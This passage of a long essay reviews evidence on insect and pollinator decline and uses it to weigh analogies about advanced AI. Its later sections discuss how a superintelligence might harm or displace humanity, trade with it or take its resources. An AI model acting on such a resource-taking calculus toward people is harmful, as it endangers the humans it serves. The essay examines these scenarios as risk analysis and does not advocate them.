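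The freshwater increase has the biggest problem, because many of the animals weren't insects. Gaume and Desquilbet (2026) state that invasive shellfish made up 95% of the biomass by the end of a record from a lake in Kazakhstan, where "insects" had seemed to increase exponentially for almost a century. Where they could separate out the insects, insect biomass had often fallen while the total rose. The University of Montpellier's *Insect Decline* explains that other data came from dragonflies colonizing ponds that a scientist had created to study them, and since a new pond starts with no dragonflies, their numbers can only go up.

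Gaume and Desquilbet also object to a step in the mathematics. To compare percentage changes across surveys, researchers often take logarithms of the counts. Zero has no logarithm, so van Klink's team added 1 to every value first. This hardly matters for large numbers, but it distorts small ones. Suppose the biomass in a trap halves from 0.2 grams to 0.1 grams. After adding 1, the ratio is:

1.1 / 1.2 ≈ 0.92

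If a catch falls from 0.2 grams to 0.1 grams, adding 1 to both figures makes the halving look like an 8% decline, because the ratio becomes 1.1/1.2. If the researchers had recorded the same catches in milligrams, the ratio would be 101/201, almost exactly a half. The estimated size of a trend can therefore depend on which unit researchers happened to use decades ago.

Van Klink admits the data contain mistakes, but told BBC Science Focus (*A massive insect study may have made a huge mistake*) that correcting them wouldn't change the results. In an email to the news site Retraction Watch, van Klink (2026) wrote that perhaps ten studies included places that researchers had altered themselves, and that most of the others his critics call experiments recorded events that happened during ordinary monitoring. He asked who could say whether an untouched forest or a place that gets a new road is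 more representative. He also complained that his critics hadn't produced their own analysis in more than five years.

That last complaint is fair. The critics' latest list of 553 errors and problems shows that the estimate is unreliable, but finding the right number requires a corrected analysis. But van Klink can't be sure that the errors cancel out. Gaume and Desquilbet found five times as many datasets where an increase was expected, such as those from restored habitats, as datasets where a decrease was expected. This suggests that the true decline is steeper than estimated.

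In January 2026 *Science* attached a permanent expression of concern to the paper, a formal warning that stops short of retraction. Retraction Watch's *‘Kicking the can down the road’* quotes the journal's explanation that it wanted people to use the latest version of the database. Gaume thinks the journal should have retracted the paper, which she says conveys "a reassuring message on insects". The critics object that the paper made the situation look too good, so the dispute is not a reason to doubt that insects are declining.

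### Common insects fell most

In a second analysis, *Disproportionate declines of formerly abundant species underlie insect loss* (2023), van Klink, Bowler and colleagues looked only at land insects, using data on 923 sites from 106 studies. The number of insects fell by 1.49% a year, with an uncertainty range of 0.79 to 2.18%. The number of species at a site fell by only about 0.3% a year, and the uncertainty range for that figure includes no change.

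Species that were the most abundant at the start declined fastest, by an average of 7.7% a year. Less abundant species declined too, by 4.6 to 6.1%, but increases in other species offset some of these losses. (The total number of insects can fall more slowly than the average species because a few species that do well can add a great many individuals.)

If a survey starts in an unusually good year for a beetle species, that species will rank among the most abundant, and its numbers will probably drop afterward even if nothing is wrong. The team estimated the size of this effect from the longest surveys and corrected for it. They also ranked species by their average numbers over the whole survey, which avoids the problem, and the most abundant species still declined fastest.

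The team lists the Rocky Mountain locust among earlier examples of abundant insects that collapsed. Large numbers don't seem to protect common insects today either. But most species in these surveys are still present after their declines, so the evidence of falling abundance gives little support to a claim about extinction.

The critics aren't satisfied with this analysis either. Van Klink says his team left out all the experimental plots and found a slightly steeper decline on land, probably because of newer data. Gaume and Desquilbet reply that the database used in the analysis still includes sites from five controlled experiments, among them a replanted rubble dump and some artificial nesting sites.

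### Moths, aphids and butterflies

Some long records show little or no overall change. *Are insects declining and at what rate?* (Bell, Blumgart and Shortall, 2020) analyzed 24 million moths and aphids caught in standardized traps across Great Britain between 1969 and 2016. Moths declined by 31%, with several recoveries. Aphid numbers fluctuated widely but had no significant trend, and three cereal pests made up about half of the catch. Moths declined in woodland, towns and coastal areas but not clearly on farmland, where you might expect the worst losses.

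A 2020 study led by Michael Crossley reported no net decline at long-term ecological research sites in the United States. Blüthgen, Staab and colleagues (2022), in *Unravelling insect declines*, reject this conclusion, partly because the study ignored an increase in sampling. If you put out twice as many traps and catch the same number of insects, the catch per trap has halved.

American butterflies are clearly declining. A 2025 analysis in *Science* led by Collin Edwards combined 35 monitoring programs and found that total butterfly numbers fell by 22% between 2000 and 2020. Thirteen times as many species declined as increased.

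These rates are easier to compare over the length of the Krefeld study:

| Record | Decline per year | Decline over 27 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flying insects in German reserves, midsummer | 6.1% | 82% |
| Insect biomass, 2019 review | 2.5% | 50% |
| Land insects, 2023 synthesis | 1.5% | 33% |
| Butterflies in the United States | 1.2% | 28% |
| Land insects, 2020 synthesis | 0.9% | 22% |
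| Moths in Great Britain | 0.8% | 19% |

The first two rows are for biomass, and the others are mainly or entirely for insect numbers. The records also overlap because the syntheses reuse many of the same surveys. Still, the Krefeld reserves stand out, and applying their rate to the rest of the world would be a mistake.

Bell and colleagues think the dispute is mostly about how fast insects are declining, not whether most groups are declining. That seems right for land insects in Europe and North America. In 2023, van Klink's team found no trend outside those two continents, probably because the surveys were so few and varied so much. The trend for freshwater insects is still unclear. Insects seem to have increased in European streams, while in US streams the number of insects fell and the number of species rose.

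### Why the traps miss most ants

Even the best of these records provides little evidence about ants. Worker ants have no wings, so a Malaise trap would catch few of them. It can catch young queens and males, but only during their brief mating flights. A colony could lose half its workers without changing the Krefeld catches, and a single mating flight near a trap could make ants look abundant for a week.

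Winged ants aren't a reliable guide to the workers either, since the two showed different trends in the Panama rainforest.

The syntheses include other kinds of survey, but few that focus on ants. Desquilbet and colleagues count only nine studies, of the 166 in the 2020 synthesis, that dealt specifically with Hymenoptera, the order that includes ants, bees and wasps, and two of those nine included bees. People can't infer that ants have declined from hearing that insects have declined by three quarters, or that flying insects are fine from seeing ants on every sidewalk.

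## What drives insect decline: farming, artificial light and climate

The Krefeld traps stood in nature reserves, so construction doesn't explain the loss of insects there. If people caused the decline, much of the cause was probably activity outside the reserves. Farming, artificial light and climate change can all reduce the numbers of hoverflies and ground beetles, though hardly anyone wants fewer of them. The builder in Hawking's analogy takes the land that ants live on, but people can also harm insects by changing conditions on land they haven't taken.

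### Farming

Planting a wheat field removes whatever grew there before, but farmers can also harm insects on land that has been farmed for centuries. They can do this by merging small fields, removing the hedges and flowery margins between them, and spraying the weeds that insects eat.

Even cutting hay kills many insects. Blüthgen and colleagues cite death rates of 50 to 80% among insects and spiders when modern machines mow a meadow, and farmers mow some German grasslands five times a year. If half the insects died at each of three cuts and nothing replaced them, an eighth would be left. But insects move in from unmown land nearby, so the number left in the meadow understates how many mowing has killed.

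Fertilizer harms bees indirectly, by helping fast-growing grasses crowd out flowers. At Rothamsted in southeast England, researchers have fertilized plots of one meadow in different ways since 1856. Balfour, Harris and colleagues counted the insects visiting flowers there over two summers (*Trade-off between pollinator-wildflower diversity & grassland yields*, 2025). The unfertilized plots had 95% more of these insects than heavily fertilized plots, and more than nine times as many bees. But the fertilized plots tended to produce more hay, which is why farmers use fertilizer.

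The Victorian design doesn't repeat each treatment on several plots, so differences in the soil may explain part of the result. The whole experiment also fits on three hectares, so bees can easily fly between plots. The counts are therefore a better measure of where bees prefer to feed than of how many bees the meadow supports. But if farmers fertilized every meadow in a region, the bees there would have no flowery plot to fly to.

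Seibold, Gossner and colleagues (2019), in *Arthropod decline in grasslands and forests is associated with landscape-level drivers*, tested whether insects decline faster on intensively used land. They sampled 150 German grasslands with sweep nets every June and August. They also set flight traps in 140 forest sites, 30 of them every year. In total they caught more than a million insects, spiders and other arthropods of about 2,700 species. These are the changes at the sites they sampled every year:

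| Measure | Grasslands, 2008 to 2017 | Forests, 2008 to 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Biomass | −67% | −41% |
| Number of individuals | −78% | −17% (not statistically significant) |
| Number of species | −34% | −36% |

Grasslands where farmers mowed, grazed and fertilized heavily had less insect life than others, but they weren't losing it any faster. The rate of loss depended more on the surrounding land. Grasslands with more crop fields within a kilometer lost more species, and the biomass of arthropods that disperse poorly fell especially fast there. If such a species dies out in one meadow, few individuals may cross the fields to recolonize it.

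The team found no such effect of surrounding farmland in the forests. But crop fields covered at most about 30% of the land around any forest site, compared with up to 90% around grasslands, so an effect would have been harder to detect.

The percentages are less reliable than the pattern. A 67% fall in nine years is about 12% a year, roughly twice the midsummer rate at Krefeld. Insects were unusually numerous in 2008, when the study began, and the grasslands lost most of their insects in the first few years. The decline doesn't depend entirely on 2008, but Seibold and colleagues warn on their website that ten years is short and that people shouldn't make too much of the exact figures.

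The link with cropland also appears in Britain. *Invertebrate biodiversity continues to decline in cropland* (Mancini, Cooke and colleagues, 2023) used volunteers' records from 1990 to 2019 and found the strongest declines in regions where crops cover more than half the land.

Pesticides are one way a field can affect insects in a reserve. For *Direct pesticide exposure of insects in nature conservation areas in Germany* (2021), Brühl, Bakanov and colleagues trapped flying insects in 21 reserves in May and August 2020, then tested the alcohol in the collecting bottles for 92 common pesticides. They found 47 of them, with an average of about 17 per reserve and a minimum of seven.

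Reserves with more farmland within two kilometers tended to have more pesticides (a moderate correlation of 0.48). Samples taken farther from the fields did not reliably contain fewer pesticides. In both months, the sample with the most pesticides and the one with the fewest came from traps nearer the middle of a reserve. Wind can carry spray into a reserve, and insects can fly out to the crops and back.

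Brühl's team measured insects' exposure to pesticides but couldn't tell how many died. The traps caught only insects that could still fly, so the amounts those insects carried hadn't killed them, and the traps missed any that spraying had killed. Most of the chemicals were fungicides and weedkillers, and the average reserve had fewer than two insecticides. The count of 17 substances may therefore make the danger sound greater than it is, although some fungicides are also toxic to insects and weedkillers remove their food.

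Keeping these chemicals out of nature reserves would be difficult. Mühlethaler and colleagues report that farmland borders German nature reserves along about 11,000 kilometers. A two-kilometer buffer around every reserve would cover around 30% of the country's arable land, according to Brühl's team.

### Artificial light

Lamps attract many night-flying insects, and about a third of them die, according to research cited in *Light-emitting diode street lights reduce last-ditch evasive manoeuvres by moths*. Bats hunt around the lamps. Many moths can hear a bat coming and dive out of its way, but they do this less often under LED streetlights. Light can also disrupt mating and egg-laying. The review *Exposure to Artificial Light at Night* describes how predators and scavengers gather on the ground near lamps.

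Street lamps attract moths from elsewhere, so their effect on a local moth population is hard to measure by counting adult moths. Boyes, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Street lighting has detrimental impacts on local insect populations*, counted caterpillars instead, which mostly stay near where they hatched. They looked at more than 500 roadside locations in southern England on Google Street View, visited 153, and chose 27 where a lit stretch of hedge or grass had a matching unlit stretch at least 60 meters away.

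Lit hedges had 47% fewer caterpillars than unlit hedges, and lit grass had 33% fewer than unlit grass. The difference was bigger under white LEDs than under older yellow sodium lamps. Caterpillars in lit places were also generally heavier. The researchers suspect that they were growing faster under stress, which could make them less healthy as adults.

The team also put temporary lamps beside fields that had never had any. Caterpillars normally climb the grass after dark to feed. Within two hours of nightfall, fewer were up in the grass under LEDs than in the dark, but sodium lamps made no clear difference. Disrupted feeding can't fully explain the roadside result, because the caterpillars under permanent streetlights had clearly been eating. Boyes and colleagues think moths probably lay fewer eggs in lit places.

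The lit hedges had fewer caterpillars than the unlit ones at every site, and streetlights are the most likely cause. The lit and unlit stretches had similar plants and amounts of building around them. But councils don't put up streetlights at random, and some of the lit stretches were near junctions, with more noise and exhaust.

The effect is large under a lamp but small across the countryside. Leaving out roads and built-up surfaces, streetlights directly light about 1.1% of the land in the region. If caterpillars are 47% scarcer on all of it, and were evenly spread to begin with, the region has lost:

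0.011 × 0.47 ≈ 0.5%

Light shining directly on caterpillars can explain very little of the 31% decline in British moths between 1969 and 2016. Boyes and colleagues also conclude that streetlights have probably been a minor cause nationally so far. The effect could be larger if lamps draw moths away from dark land nearby, but the team found no sign of this in the unlit stretches they studied.

### Climate

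An insect's body temperature largely follows that of its surroundings, so warming affects it directly. Heat and drought can kill insects or dry out the plants they eat. Warm winters can also harm dormant insects by using up the reserves they live on, as *Host–Parasitoid Phenology, Distribution, and Biological Control under Climate Change* explains. Warming can also upset an insect's timing. If a tree comes into leaf two weeks early but the caterpillars that eat it hatch only one week early, the leaves may already have toughened.

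Charlie Outhwaite and colleagues at University College London studied the combined effects of warming and farming on insects, using about 750,000 records of nearly 20,000 species from around the world. Places with intensive farming and substantial warming had 49% fewer insects than natural habitats that hadn't warmed, according to *Warming climate and agriculture halve insect populations in some areas* (2022), an announcement of the results. On warmed land with less intensive farming, insect numbers were 7% lower where natural habitat covered three quarters of the surroundings, but 63% lower where it covered one quarter. Shade from wild plants on hot days may partly explain the difference.

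The word "halve" in the title is misleading, because Outhwaite's team inferred the effects of warming and farming by comparing different places, rather than by watching populations decline. The ecologist Tom Oliver points out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at climate, agriculture and insect populations* that researchers had sampled 99.7% of the locations for only one or two years. The warmest records also tend to be the most recent, from a time when farming had had longer to do damage.

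Farming is much harder to blame for a decline in the Colorado Rockies. Sockman (2025), in *Long-term decline in montane insects under warming summers*, studied flying insects in a meadow 3,200 meters above sea level, next to the state's largest wilderness area. The nearest town is seven kilometers away and has about 600 residents. In 15 summers between 2005 and 2024, he and his helpers put tubs of soapy water in the same six spots and counted the insects that fell in. The catch declined by an average of 6.6% a year, or 72.4% in total.

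Sockman compared 59 statistical models, most of which included weather. In the best one, catches were low when the previous summer had been warm, especially in the later weeks of the season. Summer nights at the site have warmed by about 0.8°C per decade since the 1980s. Early June catches didn't grow, which suggests that insects weren't merely emerging earlier in the year.

The second-best model used the calendar year instead of temperature, so anything that rose steadily over those 20 years would fit the decline fairly well. Sockman mentions rising nitrogen and carbon dioxide in the air, which can make plants less nutritious, and natural changes in the meadow's vegetation, but he didn't test any of these. There is good evidence of a steep decline at this meadow but weaker evidence that warming caused it.

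*Contrasting 50‐Year Trends of Moth Communities Depending on Elevation and Species Traits* reports a different pattern on other mountains, where moths declined by 30 to 40% at the lowest elevations over 50 years but roughly doubled at high ones. Across the United States, *Systematic Continental Scale Monitoring by Weather Surveillance Radar Shows Fewer Insects* found no clear trend over ten years, but more insects were in the air in unusually warm summers and fewer after unusually warm winters.

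*Thermophilisation drives multi-scale declines in carabid species richness in temperate forests* (Leemans, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) compares pitfall-trap surveys of ground beetles from 1997 and 2023, carried out with the same methods in the same 54 forest plots in Flanders, northern Belgium. The catch nearly halved and the number of species fell from 97 to 83, according to the Institute of Natural Sciences' *Climate change leads to hidden biodiversity loss in Flemish forests* (2026). Species adapted to cool conditions declined by as much as 70%, while those adapted to warmth hardly increased. Two cool-adapted species that used to be common disappeared from the plots.

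The shift toward warm-adapted species is what you would expect if warming were responsible, but it accounts for only about 22% of the change in the mix of species. Leemans and colleagues classified each species by the average temperature of its range in Europe. Species from cool regions may also need damp soil, so drier forests could produce a similar shift even if warming had little effect. The survey also covers only two years, and either could have been unusual for beetles.

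Farming probably worsens the effect of climate in Flanders, because many forests there are small and isolated. A hot, dry summer may wipe out a species in one wood. Beetles that disperse poorly often can't return from another wood, even after conditions improve.

### Why the drivers are hard to separate

Nobody can say with confidence what share of insect decline each of these drivers causes, partly because many of them increased together. In *Ninety-year trends reveal sharpest insect declines in the mid-twentieth century*, Neff, Bollmann and colleagues (2026) used 1.2 million records to reconstruct where butterflies and wood-dwelling beetles lived in Switzerland from 1930 to 2021. The number of butterfly species in an average area fell fastest in the 1950s. The team linked the losses to farm mechanization, which they measured by counting tractors. But Swiss farmers were also using more fertilizer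 and pesticide and merging their fields, so tractor numbers partly reflect those changes too.

The apparent cause of decline also depends on when a study starts. In 2021 an average area had 12% fewer butterfly species than in 1930, but over the last four decades of that period the number rose by 6.5% as the climate warmed. Most of the damage came earlier, so someone with only the recent records might wrongly conclude that farming had done butterflies no harm.

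A driver can also cause a decline without getting worse. Blüthgen and colleagues give the example of a meadow that loses more insects to mowing each year than it can replace. Its insect numbers will keep falling even if the farmer never changes the mowing schedule, so researchers who look only for changes in mowing would miss the cause. Researchers also often lack records of how a driver has changed. Neither Seibold's team nor Hallmann's had data on changes in pesticide use, and the gap in Hallmann's data makes it harder to settle how much of the Krefeld decline was due to weather.

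Researchers can sometimes estimate how much decline remains after accounting for one driver. In *Long-term drought triggers severe declines in carabid beetles in a temperate forest*, ground beetles still declined by 2 or 3% a year after the analysis accounted for drought, and that remaining decline needs a separate explanation.

Even perfect records might not let us divide the decline among its drivers. Suppose farming alone would reduce insects by 10%, and warming alone would also reduce them by 10%, but together they reduce them by 50%. (These numbers are invented, but Outhwaite's team found that the two make each other's effects worse.) Without warming, the loss would be 10% instead of 50%, so warming accounts for four fifths of it. By the same reasoning, farming also accounts for four fifths, so the shares add up to 160%.

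This is less of a problem for conservation than it sounds, because removing either driver in this example would prevent most of the loss.

### Harm at a distance

The insects in the meadow Sockman studied at Molas Pass lived on land that nobody wanted, unlike the ants in Hawking's valley. If warming caused their decline, moving them a few hundred meters, as German wardens do with wood ants, would barely help, and a law against building on the meadow wouldn't help either.

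The causes of insect decline act over very different distances. A streetlight affects the hedge beside it. The pesticides on insects in German reserves seem to depend on farmland up to about two kilometers away, while greenhouse gases warm places on the other side of the world. Protecting land works well against clearing, less well against pesticides, and hardly at all against warming.

When harm happens at a distance, there is also no builder who finds the anthill and could still spare it. People who drive cars or heat houses don't face a choice about a particular meadow in Colorado, and most have never heard of it. This strongly supports the claim that harm needs no malice, because the people responsible may not even know that the insects exist.

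It also weakens one reply to the extinction claim, that a superintelligence would threaten everyone only if it wanted all the land on Earth. Even if it used a small part of the land, it could endanger people elsewhere if its activities heated the planet or poisoned the air. The harm would depend on how large those changes were and how well people could cope with them.

The insect studies show that distant harm can be severe, but they don't show it wiping out insects as a whole. Seibold and colleagues expect that continued declines could eventually drive some species extinct. They expect less sensitive species to survive, and think some of those might even benefit from having fewer competitors.

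## Managed honeybees increase while wild pollinators decline

Farming accidentally harms many insects, but people look after the western honeybee, *Apis mellifera*. Beekeepers feed it, treat its parasites and replace colonies that die, because they can sell the honey and rent out the hives to pollinate crops. Some people hope humanity could survive alongside a superintelligence in the same way, by being worth keeping.

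Bees are a good test of that hope because people find a few species far more useful than the rest. People manage only 19 of about 20,000 bee species for crop pollination, according to *Emerging threats and opportunities to managed bee species in European agricultural systems*.

### Twice as many hives as in 1961

The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) collects hive numbers from governments. Its world total rose from 49.2 million managed colonies in 1961 to 101.7 million in 2024, according to Özgül, İvgin Tunca and Özmen Özbakır (2026) in *Temperature Anomalies and Structural Change in Global and Mediterranean Apiculture Systems*. They warn that some of the change may come from how countries register and report hives. For example, only 13 of the 18 Mediterranean countries they studied had figures for 1961.

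But the extra hives can't exist only on paper, because honey production nearly tripled between 1961 and 2017. Phiri, Fèvre and Hidano (2022), in *Uptrend in global managed honey bee colonies and production*, give these regional averages from the FAO data:

| Region | Million colonies, 1961–1965 | Million colonies, 2013–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 11.4 | 41.2 |
| Europe | 21.2 | 18.1 |
| Africa | 7.3 | 17.0 |
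| North America | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| South America | 1.7 | 5.2 |
| Oceania | 0.5 | 1.1 |

Most of the growth was in Asia. Europe lost more than eight million colonies in one ten-year period, and Moritz, in *Die Ursachen des weltweiten Bienensterbens*, thinks a major reason was that there were fewer beekeepers.

Some of those losses have since reversed. Germany went from about 699,000 colonies in 2012 to 996,000 in 2022, according to figures given to the Bundestag, the German parliament. Farms in the European Union had 9.4 million hives in 2023, 16% more than in 2020 (Eurostat's *Bee-utiful growth* (2026)). Over those three years, Italy reported a 79% increase and Hungary a 34% decrease.

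### How beekeepers replace dead colonies

US beekeepers lost an estimated 40.2% of their colonies in the winter of 2024–25 and 55.6% over the whole year to April 2025, both record losses. *Preliminary Results from the 2024-2025 US Beekeeping Survey*, by Giacobino, Steinhauer and colleagues, bases these figures on answers from 2,453 beekeepers with about 8% of the country's honey-producing colonies. The uncertainty range for the annual figure is 47.9 to 61.8%.

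It would be natural to conclude that the country had less than half as many honeybee colonies as a year earlier. But the survey measures how many colonies die, not how much the total changes. It divides the deaths by all the colonies that could have died, including those the beekeepers made or bought during the year. A beekeeper who starts with 100 colonies and wants to end with 100 therefore needs:

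(100 + new colonies) × (1 − 0.556) = 100

new colonies ≈ 125

That beekeeper has 225 colonies over the year, and 125 of them die.

The cheapest way to get a new colony is usually to split a strong one. The beekeeper moves some of the workers and brood into a second box and gives the queenless half a new queen, or lets its workers raise one. Beekeepers can also buy queens, small working colonies called nucleus colonies, or packages of loose bees.

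USDA's *Honey Bee Colonies* (2026) has counts of additions and losses that cover operations with at least five colonies. For 2025 they come to:

2.64 million + 1.45 million added − 1.31 million lost ≈ 2.8 million

The count on 1 January 2026 was 2.81 million, 6% more than a year earlier. Phiri's team suggest thinking of such losses as turnover, and these numbers fit that view well.

The record losses may still have done some lasting damage. Auburn University (2026) reports about 2.4 million honey-producing colonies in 2025, down from 2.6 million before two consecutive years of record losses. This count comes from a separate USDA series, and the two series point to different conclusions about whether American beekeepers have recovered. Annual losses did fall to 39.9% in 2025–26.

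*The High Cost of Honey Bee Colony Losses* (Altschuler, Goodrich and Janzen, 2026) estimates that American beekeepers spent $161 million on rebuilding lost colonies in 2024, or 27% of their revenue. They also paid for feed and for treatments against the Varroa mite, a parasite that affected nearly half of all colonies in an average spring. Beekeepers can afford this partly because California's almond growers rent most of the country's hives every year. Without that income, they would have much less reason to replace dead colonies.

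Beekeepers in many African countries depend more on wild bees. They hang empty hives in trees and wait for a swarm to move in, as *Honey bee colony losses and causes during the active beekeeping season 2022/2023* describes.

### The same species without a keeper

In October 2025 the IUCN listed wild western honeybees as Endangered in the European Union (Honey Bee Watch's *Wild Honey Bees Receive New IUCN Red List Status* (2025)). The IUCN still has too little data to assess their status in Europe as a whole. Meanwhile, farms in EU countries report a growing number of hives.

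Colonies count as wild here only if they choose their own nest sites and their population lasts ten years without swarms from managed hives topping it up. *Red Listed*, from the British beekeeping association BIBBA, explains that the listing relies on a study by Kohl and Rutschmann. They combined survival records from 698 nest sites in seven countries and estimated that wild colonies are declining by 56% per decade.

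That estimate is a projection from survival rates, not a measured loss, so small errors in the rates matter a lot. A German colony produces about two swarms a year, so one colony becomes three, and the population stays level if a third of all colonies are alive a year later. A decline of 56% per decade is about 8% a year, which on this rough arithmetic means that 31% survive instead of 33%. The real calculation is more complicated, but it must be similarly sensitive to small errors.

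Beekeeping has probably contributed to the decline of wild honeybees. Varroa mites arrived in Europe in the 1960s and are the most likely cause of the collapse of wild populations. Beekeepers also ship queens over long distances and can't fully control which males the queens mate with, because they mate in the air. Genes suited to managed hives in one country can therefore end up in wild colonies in another, where they may be a disadvantage.

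### Other wild bees

Hive counts are not evidence about other bees. In *Are bees booming or dying off?*, the data scientist Hannah Ritchie compares using them as such to citing the number of farmed chickens when someone is worried about birds.

The IUCN now classifies at least 172 of Europe's 1,928 assessed wild bee species as threatened, up from 77 in 2014. Most of this increase may be due to better data. In 2014 the IUCN couldn't judge 57% of the species, compared with 14% now, according to IUCN's *Mounting risks threaten survival of wild European pollinators* (2025). If the 2014 list was about the same length, the threatened share of the species it could judge was:

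77 / (0.43 × 1,928) ≈ 9% in 2014

172 / (0.86 × 1,928) ≈ 10% in 2025

The number of European bee species listed as threatened has more than doubled. More species were threatened than anyone had known, but the actual number may not have grown as much as the list has. The list also includes other pollinators, and one butterfly, the Madeiran large white, is now officially extinct.

Worldwide, people recorded about 25% fewer bee species between 2006 and 2015 than in the 1990s, even though total records rose. This doesn't necessarily mean that fewer species exist, since volunteers may photograph the same common bees repeatedly. *Bee and butterfly records indicate diversity losses* points out that researchers mostly study well-known groups in places that are easy to reach. Ritchie considers a decline likely but well short of an "insectageddon".

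The timing of the decline is also disputed. *Three years of banning neonicotinoid insecticides based on sub‐lethal effects*, a 2017 article, cites research in which the number of pollinator species fell steeply between 1950 and 1970 but hardly at all between 1990 and 2009. The species common on farmland, which probably contribute most to crop pollination, weren't declining. Wild bees may have declined most when farming was changing fastest, as Swiss butterflies did.

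Turley, Biddinger and colleagues trapped more than 26,000 wild bees beside apple orchards in Pennsylvania from 2014 to 2019 and reported the results in *Six years of wild bee monitoring shows changes in biodiversity* (2022). About a third of the 40 most common species showed some sign of decline. Six years is too short to establish a trend, and the researchers don't claim one.

Honeybees are unlikely to be responsible there, because no managed hives were within two kilometers. Elsewhere they may contribute to the decline, because beekeepers can put far more honeybees in a place than would live there naturally. Those honeybees take nectar and pollen from the same flowers as wild bees and can leave diseases on the flowers. Ritchie cites a study by MacInnis, Normandin and Ziter (2023) that linked more honeybees in a city to fewer wild bee species. That link doesn't prove that the honeybees were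 the cause, because beekeepers and wild bees may prefer different neighborhoods.

### Useful, but nobody's property

The growers next to Turley's traps hadn't rented honeybees for at least 15 years, so they presumably relied on wild bees. They also sprayed their orchards with several kinds of insecticide. Although wild bees were useful to these growers, the bees received far less care than managed hives do.

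Animals provide about $16 billion worth of pollination a year in the United States, according to *Addressing emerging issues in entomology*. Honeybees account for $12 billion of that, and other animals for about $4 billion. Yet beekeepers earned only about $255 million from pollination in 2023. Wild pollinators are declining despite their value to people, which suggests that such value isn't what protects a species.

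Managed honeybees fare better than wild pollinators because somebody owns them. A beekeeper who saves a hive can rent it to an almond grower next spring. A farmer who leaves a strip of flowers for wild bees pays the whole cost, while the bees also pollinate the neighbors' crops. The farmer may reasonably decide not to leave the strip, and if every farmer does the same, they all lose pollinators they would have liked to keep.

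People could have this problem with AI if there were several competing AIs. Each might find humans useful and still neglect them, as the farmers do with wild bees, because it would bear only part of the loss. A single superintelligence that found humans useful would bear the whole loss if it harmed them.

### Why people don't trade with ants

When somebody suggests that an advanced AI might trade with humanity instead of killing it, a common answer is "We don't trade with ants". Katja Grace (2023), an AI researcher, thinks this answer gets the reason wrong by suggesting that ants have nothing people want, or that people could just take it. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, look for leaks behind walls and chase other insects off crops, but nobody can get these services by force, and all people can take from a colony is some soil and a few crumbs.

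She estimates the cost of hiring one. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar. She raises this to $5 to allow for more than bare subsistence. Based on how fast meat ants strip a carcass, she estimates that a colony can carry away about 70 grams a day, which she thinks is more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria.

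The cafeteria is a poor example because, at her figure of $35 an hour for a human cleaner, $5 buys almost nine minutes of sweeping, which may be enough for a small floor. The outside of a skyscraper is a better example. Her larger point doesn't depend on either, since even if ants were hopeless at every job, people would happily leave a plate of honey in the garden in return for the ants staying out of the kitchen.

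People can't make that offer, because ants wouldn't understand it. Grace concludes that this is why people don't trade with ants, and that the analogy fails here because AI can talk to people. She considers the objection that an AI's concepts might be as far beyond people as human concepts are beyond ants, and answers that a useful deal needs very few shared concepts. A deal as simple as "Go over there and we won't kill you" would help ants a lot. She concedes that AI will probably be able to do everything people do at some point, though perhaps not as soon as it becomes powerful.

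Commenters on the essay objected that communication isn't enough for fair trade. People can tell a dog what they want and reward it with a treat, but they rarely settle anything important that way. They own the dog, and they breed dogs to behave as they like. One commenter added that slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved. That is a serious problem for any argument that communication leads to fair trade, because a stronger party can understand a weaker one perfectly and still give orders instead of offers.

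### Survival on someone else's terms

Another commenter argued that "We don't trade with bees" is much less obviously true than the line about ants, because beekeepers give bees shelter and get honey in return. A different commenter answered that this isn't trade. Beekeepers breed bees for traits they want, sometimes by artificial insemination, truck them around the country, calm them with smoke, replace their honey with cheap syrup, and kill queens that don't perform. The first side replied that this was beside the point, because once the example is bees instead of ants, the weaker species matters to the stronger one, and you have to look at how their relationship works.

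Both sides are right because they are answering different questions. One side asks whether the species survives, and honeybees have clearly done well by that measure. The other asks whether the species controls how it lives, and managed honeybees don't decide where their hive goes or when someone splits it. The total number of managed honeybees is also a poor guide to any particular colony's chances of survival. In the survey, American beekeepers said that losing about a fifth of their colonies over a winter is acceptable.

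The list of complaints makes bees sound more controlled than they are. *Beekeepers as guardians of apitherapeutic knowledge* calls it "a little inaccurate" to describe honeybees as domesticated, because their habits are the same whether or not anyone keeps them. They still choose which flowers to visit, and a colony can leave its hive in a swarm. Factory-farmed chickens are a much worse case, because there are more of them than ever but almost nobody would want humanity to survive in those conditions.

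### When a substitute exists

The other question about usefulness is how long it lasts. One commenter on Grace's essay brought up comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than anyone in the hospital still gains by hiring a typist, because it frees up time for surgery.

Another commenter answered that this is the wrong threshold. Suppose a person's work is worth $100 a day to an AI, but the land and energy that keep the person alive could run machines worth $1,000 a day to it. Trading with the person is better for the AI than ignoring them, but taking the resources is better still. Getting rid of the typist, by contrast, wouldn't free up anything the surgeon could use. Comparative advantage shows that trade would be worthwhile if the AI had to leave people alone, but not that it would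 leave them alone.

Substitutes have already displaced bees and bee products. Western honeybees, which make more honey, have overtaken the once-dominant Asian honeybee, *Apis cerana*, in Japan and South Korea. Phiri's team also mention that cheaper petroleum products have replaced beeswax in some industries. In future, stingless bees could supplement or replace western honeybees for some crops, according to *A Global Review of the Pests and Diseases of Stingless Bees*.

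None of these substitutes has wiped out a honeybee species. Asian honeybees only lost their place in beekeepers' hives, and people still want honey for its own sake. But a useful species can become dependent on its keepers. If all European beekeepers gave up beekeeping for something better, as many seem to have done during the years when Europe lost eight million colonies, their bees would have to live with the Varroa mite without treatment. The bees would then be worse off than their ancestors were before the mite arrived.

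## Whether humanity corresponds to a colony, a species or all ants

Managed honeybees have done well as a species, even though many of their colonies die every year. Humanity's prospects look bad if it is compared with one of those colonies, but good if it is compared with the species. The ants-and-dam analogy is ambiguous in the same way, except that humanity could also be compared with the whole ant family.

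### Three ways to read the anthill

If humanity corresponds to a colony, the analogy implies that humanity dies, because Hawking's answer, as Tegmark reposted it, is about "an anthill in the region to be flooded". The best case for this reading is that all people live on one planet, so a project that changed the whole planet would reach everyone, much as water reaches every chamber of a nest. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a view of this kind, whose proponents expect an uncontrolled superintelligence to divert resources away from human use at some point. They think this would almost certainly end civilization and would probably kill everyone.

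*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) makes a more modest comparison, suggesting that superintelligent beings might wipe out a city of ordinary humans as readily as people destroy an anthill to build a motorway. A city is a better match for a nest than humanity as a whole, because other cities would remain.

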